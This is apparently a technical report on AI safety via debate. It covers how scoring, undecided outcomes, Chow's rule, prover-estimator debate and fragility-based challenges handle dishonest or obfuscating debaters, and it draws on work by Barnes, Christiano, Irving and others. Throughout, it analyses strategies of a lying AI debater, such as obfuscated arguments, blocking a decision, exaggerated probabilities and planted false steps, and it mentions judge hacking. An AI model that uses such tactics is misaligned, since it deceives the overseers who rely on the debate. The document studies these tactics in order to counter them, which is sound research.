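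The penalty for a failed case would also apply to honest debaters. Someone with a long, correct argument that the judge would accept 15% of the time should stay silent if the penalty is 0.25. Where the judge can't distinguish correct arguments from obfuscated ones, both have about the same chance of acceptance, so no penalty will deter only the obfuscated ones.

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposed a different scoring scheme to make beaten debaters stop. The judge scores each turn separately. A debater gains 1 point for an apparently decisive refutation of the previous argument, the debater who made that argument loses 2, and a debater who concedes loses nothing further. The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the debate might end right after a false reply, before the opponent can answer it. If it ends there with probability s, and the opponent would otherwise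 refute the reply, the debater who made the reply scores 1 − 2(1 − s) = 2s − 1 on average. This is negative when s is below one half, so conceding is better. If the penalty were only 1, the average would be s, and a beaten debater should always try a false reply.

Demski saw problems with this scheme. If debaters can always find something false that convinces the judge, the safe course is to concede immediately, even to a liar. Early concessions also leave little training data from the later stages of a debate. After a discussion with a reader, Demski added that the post gave little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scores.

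A debater deciding whether to raise an objection also has to choose between gambling and stopping. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in late 2019. They noticed that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has an incentive to raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. If that debater could get ⊥ instead, at v = 0, ⊥ would be worth as much as an even chance of winning, so only an objection with better than even odds would be worth the risk. But the losing debater would also have a new reason to aim for ⊥.

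### Blocking a decision

A dishonest debater who can't win may still obfuscate to stop the honest side from winning, which this report calls blocking. Barnes and colleagues worried that a debater could force a draw by resting their case on an argument too long or confusing for either side to understand. Turning a certain loss into ⊥ gains a full point at v = 0 and half a point at v = −0.5. The incentive disappears only at v = −1, but every gamble is then worth taking because ⊥ scores the same as a loss.

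Barnes ran into such an argument while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that, without friction or other energy losses, it had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water should go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't point to the mistake.

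Whether the Bernoulli argument can block a decision depends on the rule for returning ⊥. Suppose the judge returns ⊥ whenever they feel confused after hearing everything. On its own, the perpetual motion argument would convince them 90% of the time, but the Bernoulli argument leaves them confused in 80% of debates. The honest side then wins 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of the time. At v = 0, the dishonest debater's average payoff rises from −0.9 to −0.18, even though they never win.

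Now suppose the judge assesses each case separately against a fixed standard. The Bernoulli argument is no part of the perpetual motion case, so it can't reduce that case's 90% chance of acceptance. It can produce ⊥ only by meeting the standard itself and creating a contradiction. If the judge accepts a false case with probability at most ε, then:

P(correct decision) ≥ P(judge accepts the honest case) − ε

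With ε at 1%, the honest side still wins at least 89% of the time. The inequality holds even if the two rulings are correlated. The percentages are invented, but the inequality shows why blocking fails under separate assessment.

Barnes and colleagues thought the perpetual motion argument might win because it was simpler and more compelling, but they didn't want to rely on this. They wanted the judge to settle a debate by ruling on one very small claim, which they thought was more likely to work in unfamiliar subjects than weighing two large arguments against each other. Assessing the two arguments separately at least removes the need to compare them.

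Allowing undecided outcomes doesn't help if the dishonest debater can cause the same confusion while attacking the honest case, for example by bringing up Bernoulli or insisting that the perpetual motion argument has a flaw somewhere. The judge should therefore count only checkable objections to particular steps. The judge also needs a separate time allowance for each case, or a long false argument could use up the time for reading a short correct one.

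Debaters can also block by using vague language. Barnes and colleagues found that a judge can't simply rule against whoever is ambiguous, because honest debaters inevitably make ambiguous statements too. In a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air in one step, and only the ice in another. Their remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was challenged later, so it can't tailor its meaning to the challenge, and the questioner can quote its answer to the judge. They found this promising in practice but warned that it might introduce new ways to force a draw.

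### Chow's rule for the judge

A judge who works with probabilities also has to decide how much confidence is enough to give an answer. The standard method in statistics is Chow's rule, which applies to a classifier that may abstain. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes the rule with a penalty of 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and c for abstaining. If the more probable answer has probability q, giving that answer has an expected penalty of 1 − q. The judge should therefore abstain when 1 − q is greater than c, which means when q is below 1 − c.

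If the penalty c for abstaining is 0.1, the judge answers "yes" when the probability of x is above 0.9, answers "no" when it is below 0.1, and otherwise abstains by returning ⊥. At a probability of 0.95, the expected penalty for answering "yes" is 0.05, which is less than the penalty for abstaining. At 0.8 it is 0.2, so the judge abstains. If c is 0.5 or higher, the judge has no reason to abstain on a yes-or-no question, because the more probable answer always has a probability of at least one half.

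The judge only needs to know whether the probability is high enough for a decision, not its precise value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, with c = 0.2, knowing that the probability is above 0.88 is as good as knowing that it is above 0.96, because either is enough for a decision. The rule also applies when errors have unequal costs. Suppose clearing code that contains a backdoor costs 10, while reporting a backdoor that isn't there costs 1. With c = 0.1, the judge should clear the code only when the probability of a backdoor is below 1%, but can report one when it is above 90%.

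All this assumes that the probabilities are right. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that the rule performs badly when the probability estimates contain significant errors and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

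Debaters can also manipulate the judge's probabilities. If their arguments make the judge 95% confident in answers that are right only 70% of the time, the judge still answers, and its average penalty is 0.3, three times the penalty for abstaining. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) notes that debate training normally updates only the debaters and keeps the judge fixed. The judge's estimates can therefore get worse as the debaters improve.

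*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett, 2025) models a decision-maker who sets a rule for choosing the winner, and two better-informed agents who only want to win and choose their arguments in response to the rule. The true state of the world restricts which arguments each agent can make, so the decision-maker can learn something about that state from the arguments. Obfuscated arguments don't fit this assumption well, because if a debater can make an equally convincing one whichever answer is true, the judge learns almost nothing from it.

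Chow's rule also makes it easy to block a decision. Suppose x is true, and Alice has brought the judge to 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1. The threshold is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Bob can get ⊥ just by saying something that seems slightly more than twice as likely if x is false as if it is true. To get the wrong answer, he has to bring the odds down to 1 to 9, a factor of 171. A threshold high enough to prevent serious mistakes can therefore leave the honest side with a very small margin.

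### Scoring probabilities and paying to continue

Debaters often have to state probabilities, and simply rewarding the better answer encourages them to exaggerate. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The judge prefers the dishonest answer whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time.

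Barnes and Christiano's solution was to train debaters to maximise their expected score under a proper scoring rule, instead of their chance of winning. Under such a rule, a debater gets the best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. One such rule gives each debater the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the claim is true, the dishonest debater finishes ahead by ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02. If it is false, they finish behind by ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. On average they lose by 0.086, although they come out ahead in 98 debates out of 100.

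When both debaters think a claim is equally likely to be true or false, both can say 50%, and they get the same score whatever the answer is. Neither can expect to gain by exaggerating. In effect this is a draw at v = 0. But nobody can calculate the scores until someone finds out whether the claim is true. If the judge can't settle it, the scoring rule gives no payoff, and the protocol still needs a value for ⊥.

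Barnes and Christiano also had to deal with probabilities that depend on each other. Suppose an honest debater faces a two-step argument and knows that exactly one step is false, but not which. If the debater gives each step a 50% chance of being true, multiplying the two gives the argument a 25% chance of being sound, although the debater knows it is unsound. Under their rules, the debater's answer about the second step assumes that the first is true, so the probabilities are 50% and 0%, and their product is correctly zero. This lets an honest debater state the objection accurately, but it doesn't show the judge that the objection is right, because a dishonest debater can state the same probabilities about a correct argument.

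Their recursion payments, under which a debater gives up part of their score to continue, deal more directly with a stalled debate. Suppose a debater gives up r for another round, would get v for stopping, and expects to win with probability w after that round. Continuing is worthwhile if 2w − 1 − r > v. At v = 0 and r = 0.1, w has to be above 0.55. If both debaters see an even chance, neither will continue, and the debate ends. This is a natural point for the judge to return ⊥, since neither expects to gain enough from further argument.

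The deduction of r per round also limits how long an honest argument can be. A debater who is certain to win after n rounds earns 1 − nr. At r = 0.05, twenty rounds use up the entire reward, so a true claim that takes longer to establish would stay undecided. A smaller deduction allows longer arguments but reduces the penalty for stalling.

Payments don't stop obfuscation either. If the judge settles a debate by checking one of 1,024 steps and only one is false, the dishonest debater's average payoff is about 0.998. After paying 0.05 for each of ten rounds, they still have nearly 0.5 left.

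### What debaters learn from draws

In the setup Bowman described, a judge who is 75% confident in one side gives that debater a small positive reward and the other a small negative one. At 50%, both would get zero. A draw therefore provides little or no training signal.

Changing v doesn't solve this. Reinforcement learning typically strengthens behaviour that scored above average and weakens behaviour that scored below it. If all of a debater's attempts on a question end in ⊥, they all score v, so none is above average whether v is 0 or −0.5. If one attempt in ten wins and the rest are draws worth 0, the average is 0.1. The winning attempt is 0.9 above average and each draw is 0.1 below, so the debater can learn from the difference.

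Debaters therefore learn mainly from questions they can already decide at least occasionally. If 900 of 1,000 training questions always end in ⊥, the other 100 provide the entire signal, and the debaters improve on the 900 only if skills learned on easier questions carry over. Adding more questions as hard as the 900 wouldn't help.

A demanding standard for a complete case makes this harder, because a debater who fixes nine gaps out of ten still gets v. Barnes and colleagues had a similar worry about their own rules, that debaters may never discover the honest strategies that win if the judge reliably prefers complete honesty to dishonesty but doesn't reward being less dishonest. A reader replied that when judges catch lies, the debater who lies more often will usually get caught first, which would somewhat encourage honesty, but thought this depended a lot on whether judges punished mistakes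 about irrelevant points.

Developers could give partial credit for an incomplete case. This would provide a signal on harder questions, but it would also reward arguments that only look nearly complete. Models trained on a judge's approval can learn to exploit the judge, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found for a model trained without an opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use graded rewards, but theirs depend on how stable the argument is.

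## Prover-estimator debate, where an obfuscated argument earns almost nothing

In the original debate game, a debater who suspects a flaw in an argument has to say where it is. Prover-estimator debate puts that burden on the debater who made the argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then has to pick a subclaim that Bob has misjudged and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If neither of them can locate the flaw in her argument, she can't do this better than chance, and the argument earns her almost nothing.

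Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published the protocol in June 2025. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a corrected version in July 2026, after three new co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem. The error was in the definition of stability, the property that small errors about the subclaims cannot reverse the conclusion.

### The rules and the rewards

Alice begins by answering the question yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has four steps:

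1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or correct.
2. She breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and it becomes the current claim for the next round.

In the last round there is nothing left to break down, and the judge rules on the current claim directly.

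The conditional estimates in step 3 let Bob say, for example, that exactly one of ten steps is wrong without saying which. Overall, he gives each step a 90% chance of being right, but he gives the tenth no chance if the first nine are right.

In Brown-Cohen and Irving's description, Alice's reward in round k is proportional to r^k, where r is a fixed number greater than 2. The judge works out what Bob's new estimates imply about the current claim and compares this with his earlier estimate for it:

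reward in round k = ± r^k × (gap between the earlier estimate and the implied one)

The sign is positive if Alice named the right direction and negative if she named the wrong one. If she called the estimate correct, she gets zero. In the last round, the judge's ruling (1 for true, 0 for false) replaces the implied estimate. The full protocol also gives Alice a small reward at the start, which on average equals Bob's probability for her answer. Bob's total is the negative of Alice's, so the game is zero-sum.

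Suppose the claim is that a town flooded in 1851. Alice supports it with a parish register, a newspaper and an insurance record, and everyone agrees that the claim stands if at least two of the three are genuine. In fact all three are. There are two rounds and r is 10, so the gap counts ten times in the first round and a hundred times in the second. Alice is honest, and the table shows her rewards for four ways Bob could play:

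| Bob's estimate for the flood | His estimate for each document | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 50.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.5 | −5 | 100 | 95.5 |

In the second row, Bob understates the chance of a flood and then tells the truth about the documents. If all three are genuine, the town certainly flooded, so his new estimates imply 100%. Alice had called his 50% too low, and she gets 10 × 0.5 = 5.

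In the third row, Bob keeps up the lie. If each document independently has a 50% chance of being genuine, there is also a 50% chance that at least two are, so his estimates are consistent and Alice gets nothing in the first round. She then picks the newspaper and says his estimate for it is too low. The judge finds that the newspaper is genuine, so Alice gets 100 × 0.5 = 50.

In the fourth row, Bob makes Alice lose the first round by moving his estimates even further from the truth. He loses more in the second round as a result, because the rewards grow tenfold. Bob does best by being honest from the start, which limits Alice to 1.

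Alice could tailor her evidence to the objection under debate. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a copy of Alice supply the evidence for the last round without seeing the rest of the debate, so the evidence has to fit a single argument, whichever path the debate took.

### Why a lie earns nothing on average

Now suppose Alice defends a false claim with an obfuscated argument of 1,000 steps. The argument holds only if every step is right, but exactly one is wrong, and neither debater knows which.

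Bob gives the claim a probability of zero. He then says exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, so every step has a 99.9% chance of being right. These estimates are consistent because one wrong step defeats the argument. The first round gives no reward.

In the second round, Alice picks a step and calls Bob's estimate too low. If the step is right, which happens 999 times out of 1,000, she gets 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If it is the wrong one, she loses 100 × 0.999 = 99.9. Her average reward is:

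0.999 × 0.1 − 0.001 × 99.9 = 0

If Alice calls the estimate too high, the signs reverse and the average is still zero. If she had admitted at the start that the claim was false, she would have earned 1 from Bob's estimate.

Alice could add a round by breaking the chosen step into 1,000 more steps. If only one of those could be wrong, Bob's error on a sound step would fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million, while the reward would rise only tenfold. The same strategy works when Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into intervals, because Bob can spread the probability over them without choosing one.

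In less tidy cases, Bob has to adjust his estimates to anything Alice can detect. Suppose Alice has written a large program and claims that each of its functions works. Half of the functions have tests, and 90% of the tested functions work, but only 40% of the untested ones do. If Bob gives every function a 65% chance, his estimates are right on average, but Alice can still profit by calling them too low for tested functions and too high for untested ones. In the last round, this would earn her an average of 100 × 0.25 = 25. Once Bob gives 90% and 40% instead, Alice can profit only if she notices something else that separates working functions from broken ones, and Bob can then use it too.

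Brown-Cohen and colleagues call estimates like these indistinguishable from the truth. This means that every test Alice could carry out gives nearly the same average result, with a difference of less than δ, on answers drawn at random from Bob's probabilities as on the true answers to the subclaims. Bob can meet this standard without knowing the true answers, as long as his estimates have no error that Alice can systematically detect.

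Under the soundness theorem, such estimates limit Alice's average total reward, in the units of the example, to the share of questions she answers correctly plus a small error that depends on δ. A dishonest Alice therefore earns almost nothing, even if she chooses subclaims that neither debater can solve. But δ has to be very small because the later rewards are large. If Alice can reliably detect an error of one percentage point in the last round of the two-round game, she gains 100 × 0.01 = 1, as much as an honest answer earns.

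### How to construct Bob's strategy, and what it costs

The proof constructs Bob's estimates by online gradient descent. Bob starts by treating every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely. If his estimates differ from the truth by an average of at least δ on one of Alice's tests, the method shifts them slightly to reduce the difference and rescales them into valid probabilities. It repeats this until no such test is left.

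With q subclaims there are 2^q combinations, and the method needs a number of steps proportional to 2^q/δ². To use the result on a new question, Bob repeats the corrections, running Alice's tests as he goes. He updates every combination at every step, so his computation is proportional to 2^(2q)/δ², apart from smaller factors. The 2^(2q) factor is about a million for ten subclaims and about a trillion for twenty. Halving δ quadruples the computation.

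Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep q fixed as the questions get longer. Suppose a question is n bits long and a full check of the argument takes n^c steps. With δ as small as their equilibrium theorem needs, their bound on Bob's computation grows roughly as n³, so if c is greater than 3, Bob needs less computation than a full check once questions are long enough. But the bound includes a fixed factor of 2^(2q), and their theorem sets q at around c × (8/ε)^c, where ε is the size of error that the argument can tolerate. With ε at 0.1 and c at 4, q is about 164 million, and 2^(2q) has nearly 100 million digits. These are upper bounds, and a trained Bob might need far less computation, but they don't show that any actual debate would be practical.

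Developers also can't carry out the construction, because every correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. The theorem shows only that a strategy of limited size exists, so training would have to find it in some other way.

### Stability and the reward for honesty

To be useful, the protocol has to reward Alice for a correct argument even when Bob tries to prevent it, since a protocol that never rewarded her would also discourage lies. The completeness half of the theorem establishes this reward, provided that Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and that the way she breaks down the claim is stable.

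Let ρ be the largest factor by which errors can grow from the subclaims to the conclusion. If Bob's estimate for each subclaim is off by at most b, his implied probability for the conclusion is off by at most ρ × b. In the flood example, overturning the claim takes two forged documents. If Bob gives each document at most a 10% chance of being forged, he expects at most 0.3 forgeries among the three documents. The chance of two or more is at most half of that, or 15%, so ρ is 1.5.

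For the two-round game, a short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose Bob's estimate for a true claim is off by a, and his worst estimate for a subclaim is off by b. An honest Alice always names the right direction and picks the worst estimate:

- At the start she gets 1 − a.
- In round 1 she gets at least r × (a − ρb), because the implied estimate is off by at most ρb.
- In round 2 she gets r² × b.

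Her total is therefore at least:

1 + (r − 1) × a + r × (r − ρ) × b

As long as r is at least ρ, the last two terms can't be negative, and Alice gets at least 1 however Bob plays. The same calculation works for longer debates. Bob's error may shrink by a factor of up to ρ each time Alice moves to a subclaim, but the reward grows by a factor of r, so he never gains by hiding the lie deeper in the argument.

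Suppose an honest Alice has an argument whose 1,000 steps must all be right, and all are. Bob can play as he did against the obfuscated argument. He gives her true claim a probability of zero and says that exactly one step is wrong, so he gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right. He is lying about the claim, but his estimate for each step is off by only 0.1 percentage points, far less than an ε of 10 points. His estimates are consistent, so the first round pays nothing. In the second round, Alice says his estimate for one step is too low, and the judge agrees that the step is right, so she gets 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

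An honest Alice with this argument earns a tenth of what the flood argument guarantees her, and a dishonest Alice with an obfuscated argument of the same length earns zero on average. In this example ρ is 1,000 because Bob's small errors can add up across all the steps.

Developers could raise r to 1,000 so that the long argument earns a full point. But the last round would then be worth up to a million, and Bob would have to keep his detectable errors below one in a million to stop a dishonest Alice from earning that point too. According to Brown-Cohen and Irving, r must be at least 1/ε, so choosing r also determines how stable Alice's arguments must be.

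The corrected definition of stability uses the overall probability of each subclaim, as in the calculation of ρ above. The original definition used conditional probabilities and can miss correlated errors. Suppose Bob says there is a 10% chance that the same person forged all three flood documents, and that otherwise all are genuine. Each estimate is off by ten points, and so is the conclusion. Under the original definition, this isn't a small error, because Bob is certain that the second document is forged if the first one is. An argument could therefore count as stable even if it couldn't withstand this error.

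Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement where the evidence rests on imprecise human judgments. They compare it with the sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. Their reasoning is convincing for the flood, but less so for a mathematical proof, which may be perfectly reliable even though it depends on every step.

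### Near-zero reward as an undecided outcome

In prover-estimator debate, Alice always answers yes or no, and there is no explicit ⊥ verdict. The judge's rulings produce a payoff, not a decision for one side. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded. If her arguments are stable and she can answer the subclaims, then at equilibrium she answers more than a 1 − 4ε fraction of the questions correctly. If she can't find such arguments, her payoff falls below a known threshold.

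Suppose Alice averages 0.7 over many questions, in the units of the flood example, and the error term is 0.05. The soundness theorem then implies that she answers at least 65% of them correctly. This holds only if Bob's estimates are as good as the theorem requires, since a badly trained Bob could lose heavily to a dishonest Alice. An average well above 1 would be a sign that Bob is losing in this way.

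An overseer can learn very little from an average of 0.1, because Alice may be lying, or she may be honest and have only unstable arguments. So the overseer can reasonably treat a high payoff as support for her answers and a payoff near zero as leaving them undecided. The protocol also gives Alice something like the option of accepting a draw. If she calls every estimate correct, she keeps whatever Bob's first estimate earned her and risks nothing.

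But one debate almost never reveals whether an argument is obfuscated, so it doesn't give a verdict on a single claim. Bob gives the same estimates for both 1,000-step arguments. If Alice calls one of those estimates too low, she gets 0.1 every time when the argument is correct, and 999 times out of 1,000 when it is obfuscated, with a large loss the other time. Under the two-debate rule, by contrast, the judge would return ⊥ for the particular claim that neither side could establish.

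The overseer also can't tell from a low average over many questions which answers to distrust. An average of 0.5 could mean that Alice has stable arguments for half of the questions and none for the rest, or that she has moderately unstable arguments for all of them. After training, the system will still answer yes or no to every question, including those where it wasn't rewarded for being right.

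Brown-Cohen and Irving say that safety doesn't require stability, because the soundness theorem doesn't depend on it. However unstable Alice's argument is, a good enough Bob can keep her from profiting from a lie. Without stability, though, she loses the guaranteed reward for telling the truth.

The prover needs only one stable argument for each claim. If she has both a fragile proof and a broad body of evidence, training will favour the evidence because it earns more. Whether most true claims have a stable argument is an open question. One way to construct one is to take a majority vote over independent evidence, although *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* argues that this can fail when the evidence isn't independent.

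### Barnes's objections

Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about how serious obfuscated arguments are. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading, and expected the researchers to change it. The July 2026 version has the same title, though its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

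Jacob Pfau replied to Barnes and asked why she wasn't more impressed. He suggested that she might already have seen obfuscated arguments as a threat only to completeness, or that she might think the mere existence of a good strategy for Bob was too weak a result to matter in practice. Barnes confirmed the first guess and objected that the protocol didn't solve the examples in the 2020 post.

The RSA-2048 example illustrates her objection. Prover-estimator debate deals well with the debater who claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. But suppose the honest debater's proof that the primality test works has 100,000 steps, all of which must be right. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong, and in a two-round game with r = 10, the honest debater earns 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001. Both arguments earn almost nothing, so a reader who treats low rewards as undecided would leave the question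 open, as the judge did under the two-debate rule.

Barnes thought the two arguments differed in a way that a better protocol could use. The honest debaters have mathematical concepts that let them quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is true, so they could find a false step in the proof if there were one. Nobody has a comparable way to tell which interval contains a factor. In prover-estimator debate, being able to check lemmas lets the honest debater truthfully say that every step of the proof is right, but she gains very little by correcting Bob's estimates, which are already very close to 100%.

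She also hoped that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because debaters usually have a compact, stable argument for anything they know. She doubted that debaters always have such an argument, and mentioned Paul Christiano's example of translation learned without any parallel texts. But she also thought that the people in her own experiments might have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

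Another reader, Thomas Kwa, asked what kind of claim might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that the definition seemed strong, because it required the error in a conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. This would exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be right. She was describing the 2025 definition. The corrected one lets errors grow by a factor of ρ, so a ten-step proof is admissible if r is at least 10. But if each of those steps needs a ten-step proof of its own, the number of steps and the largest reward both grow tenfold with every level. An honest Alice's guaranteed point becomes a smaller and smaller part of what is at stake, and the debaters gain little over checking the steps one by one.

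Barnes also pointed out that stability trades off against compactness. An argument with a lot of redundant evidence may be very stable but too large to explore. She thought the important thing was how quickly a debate produces evidence about which debater is dishonest.

Irving replied that, besides stability and compactness, the protocol requires Alice to know the answers to her own subclaims. Without this third condition, anyone could make an argument stable by mathematically re-encoding the problem so that there was always plenty of independent evidence, but the debaters might not be able to answer the resulting questions. He also agreed with Barnes's overall assessment and wanted more experiments with people, along with datasets designed to reveal obfuscated arguments.

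Pfau suggested one such dataset, to find out how often stable arguments exist. Debaters would argue about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, and they would see the textbook's proof but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that was also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't show which proof the textbook used. The debaters would have to argue about which proof was more natural or clearer, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

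### What the guarantee assumes

Because the soundness theorem holds only on average, the equilibrium result doesn't identify which questions Alice gets wrong. With ε at 1%, it guarantees she answers more than 96% of questions correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed an average-case analysis was necessary, but the later protocol of Li and colleagues doesn't rely on one.

The order in which the debaters choose their strategies matters too. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Alice commits first, and Bob's estimates are constructed for her particular strategy. Suppose Bob has corrected his estimates after learning that Alice can tell tested functions from untested ones. If she then learns to spot functions copied from an outdated library, she can profit from his estimates again until he corrects for that too. A training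 method that updates both debaters at once may never reach the equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), agents trained on games of this kind exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no information.

Finally, Bob must know what Alice knows. In the theorem, he can use every function available to her. Suppose instead that Alice planted the false step in the 1,000-step argument herself, and Bob can't recognise it. He gives it a 99.9% chance of being right, like all the others. Alice picks that step and says his estimate is too high. The judge finds the step false, and she earns 100 × 0.999 = 99.9 for exposing the flaw in her own argument, although her original answer was wrong. Besides using similar models for the two debaters, Irving suggested letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or context, so that she can't hide such a step from him.

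## Challenging a fragile argument, and the computing cost of a decision

In prover-estimator debate, Bob needs probability estimates that Alice can't beat, but she can beat them if she knows something he doesn't. Li and colleagues, who also worked on the corrected version of that protocol, designed a game in which Bob doesn't have to estimate anything. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob can then either show that small errors in the subclaims could reverse her conclusion, in which case she loses, or draw one subclaim at random and continue the debate on that.

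### The rules

Before the debate starts, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims into a conclusion, the number of levels d, and a limit on how fragile each step may be. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that has done a social science research project and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. The claim stands if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. If there are 99 papers, there are 99 subclaims, one for each.

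Alice begins by answering yes or no. Each level then has three steps:

1. Alice lists the subclaims and says whether each one is true or false. If these answers don't imply the answer she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how fragile her conclusion is. If the result is above the limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it at the next level.

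After d levels, the judge answers the last subclaim directly. Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Fractional block sensitivity, ρ, measures how fragile an argument is. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims that would reverse Alice's conclusion if she had got all of them wrong. If she says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, each of those 50 is a sensitive block by itself. If she says 66, the smallest sensitive blocks contain 17 papers, because losing 17 leaves only 49.

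To compute ρ, give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least zero. The blocks that contain any one subclaim may weigh at most 1 together, and the total should be as large as possible:

ρ = max Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B, where for every subclaim i, the blocks containing i have a total weight of at most 1

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes this as a packing problem. If many small blocks fit without overlapping, a small error in any one of many separate places could reverse the conclusion. When 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, each of those 50 forms its own block at full weight, so ρ = 50.

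Dividing the weights by ρ turns them into probabilities. In the same example, exactly one of the 50 papers is wrong and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, so every paper has a 98% chance of being right even though the conclusion is certainly wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that ρ, computed at the true answers, equals the stability factor in prover-estimator debate. For the flood claim, which needed two genuine documents out of three, each of the three pairs has a weight of one half, and the total is again 1.5.

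Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives a weight t_i of at least zero to each subclaim:

ρ = min Σ t_i over all subclaims i, where every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1

With 66 supporting papers out of 99, the best solution gives each of them a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues consider a large field in which two thirds of the papers support the claim. One sixth of all the papers would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ = (2/3)/(1/6) = 4. With 50 supporting papers out of 99, each of them needs a weight of 1, so ρ is again 50.

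Bob can also use the first program to prove his objection, because any valid packing gives a lower bound on ρ. If the limit is 4 and Alice claims the support of 50 out of 99 papers, he only needs to name five of them. Each one alone could reverse the majority, so ρ is at least 5.

These solutions are easy to find because the papers are interchangeable. The full dual has a separate condition for every sensitive block, and 66 papers contain more than 10^15 groups of 17. Li and colleagues describe Bob's strategy as efficiently computable, which is reasonable when there are few subclaims or the combining rule is simple. But an irregular rule for 99 subclaims could be very hard to analyse.

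The weights matter more when some subclaims are more important than others. Suppose a laboratory result stands if the calibration and at least two of three measurements were right, and Alice says that all four were. A mistake in the calibration or in any two measurements reverses the result. The dual gives the calibration a weight of 1 and each measurement a weight of one half, so ρ is 2.5. Bob draws the calibration 40% of the time and each measurement 20% of the time. If there are mistakes that reverse the result, he has at least a 40% chance of drawing a false subclaim. If he chose uniformly, he would have only a 25% chance when the calibration was the only false subclaim.

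Chen and colleagues relied on uniform spot checks in their single-prover protocols. Li and colleagues show that the robustness condition for those protocols is a special case of a limit on ρ. If a conclusion survives errors in any fraction ε of the answers, ρ is at most about 1/ε.

The connection between ρ and checking comes from an older question in complexity theory. In *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, Scott Aaronson studied how many entries of a claimed input a randomised verifier must look up, on average, to check it. In *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, Kulkarni and Tal (2016) report that this number equals fractional block sensitivity up to a constant factor.

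### How a random draw finds a lie

Suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer and her decomposition has passed Bob's check. At least one of her answers to the subclaims must be wrong, because correct answers would have led to the correct conclusion. If she corrected all of her wrong answers, the conclusion would be reversed, so the wrong answers form a sensitive block. The dual gives every sensitive block a weight of at least 1, out of a total of ρ. If Bob draws each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight, then:

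P(Bob draws a false subclaim) ≥ 1/ρ

Alice can make her argument look more robust, but only by telling more lies. Suppose that just 49 of the 99 papers really support the claim, so the right answer is no:

| Supporting papers Alice claims | How many of them are lies | ρ | Chance that Bob draws a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

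With a limit of 4, Bob can reject the claim of 50 papers immediately. If any larger number passes his check, he has at least a one in four chance of drawing a lie.

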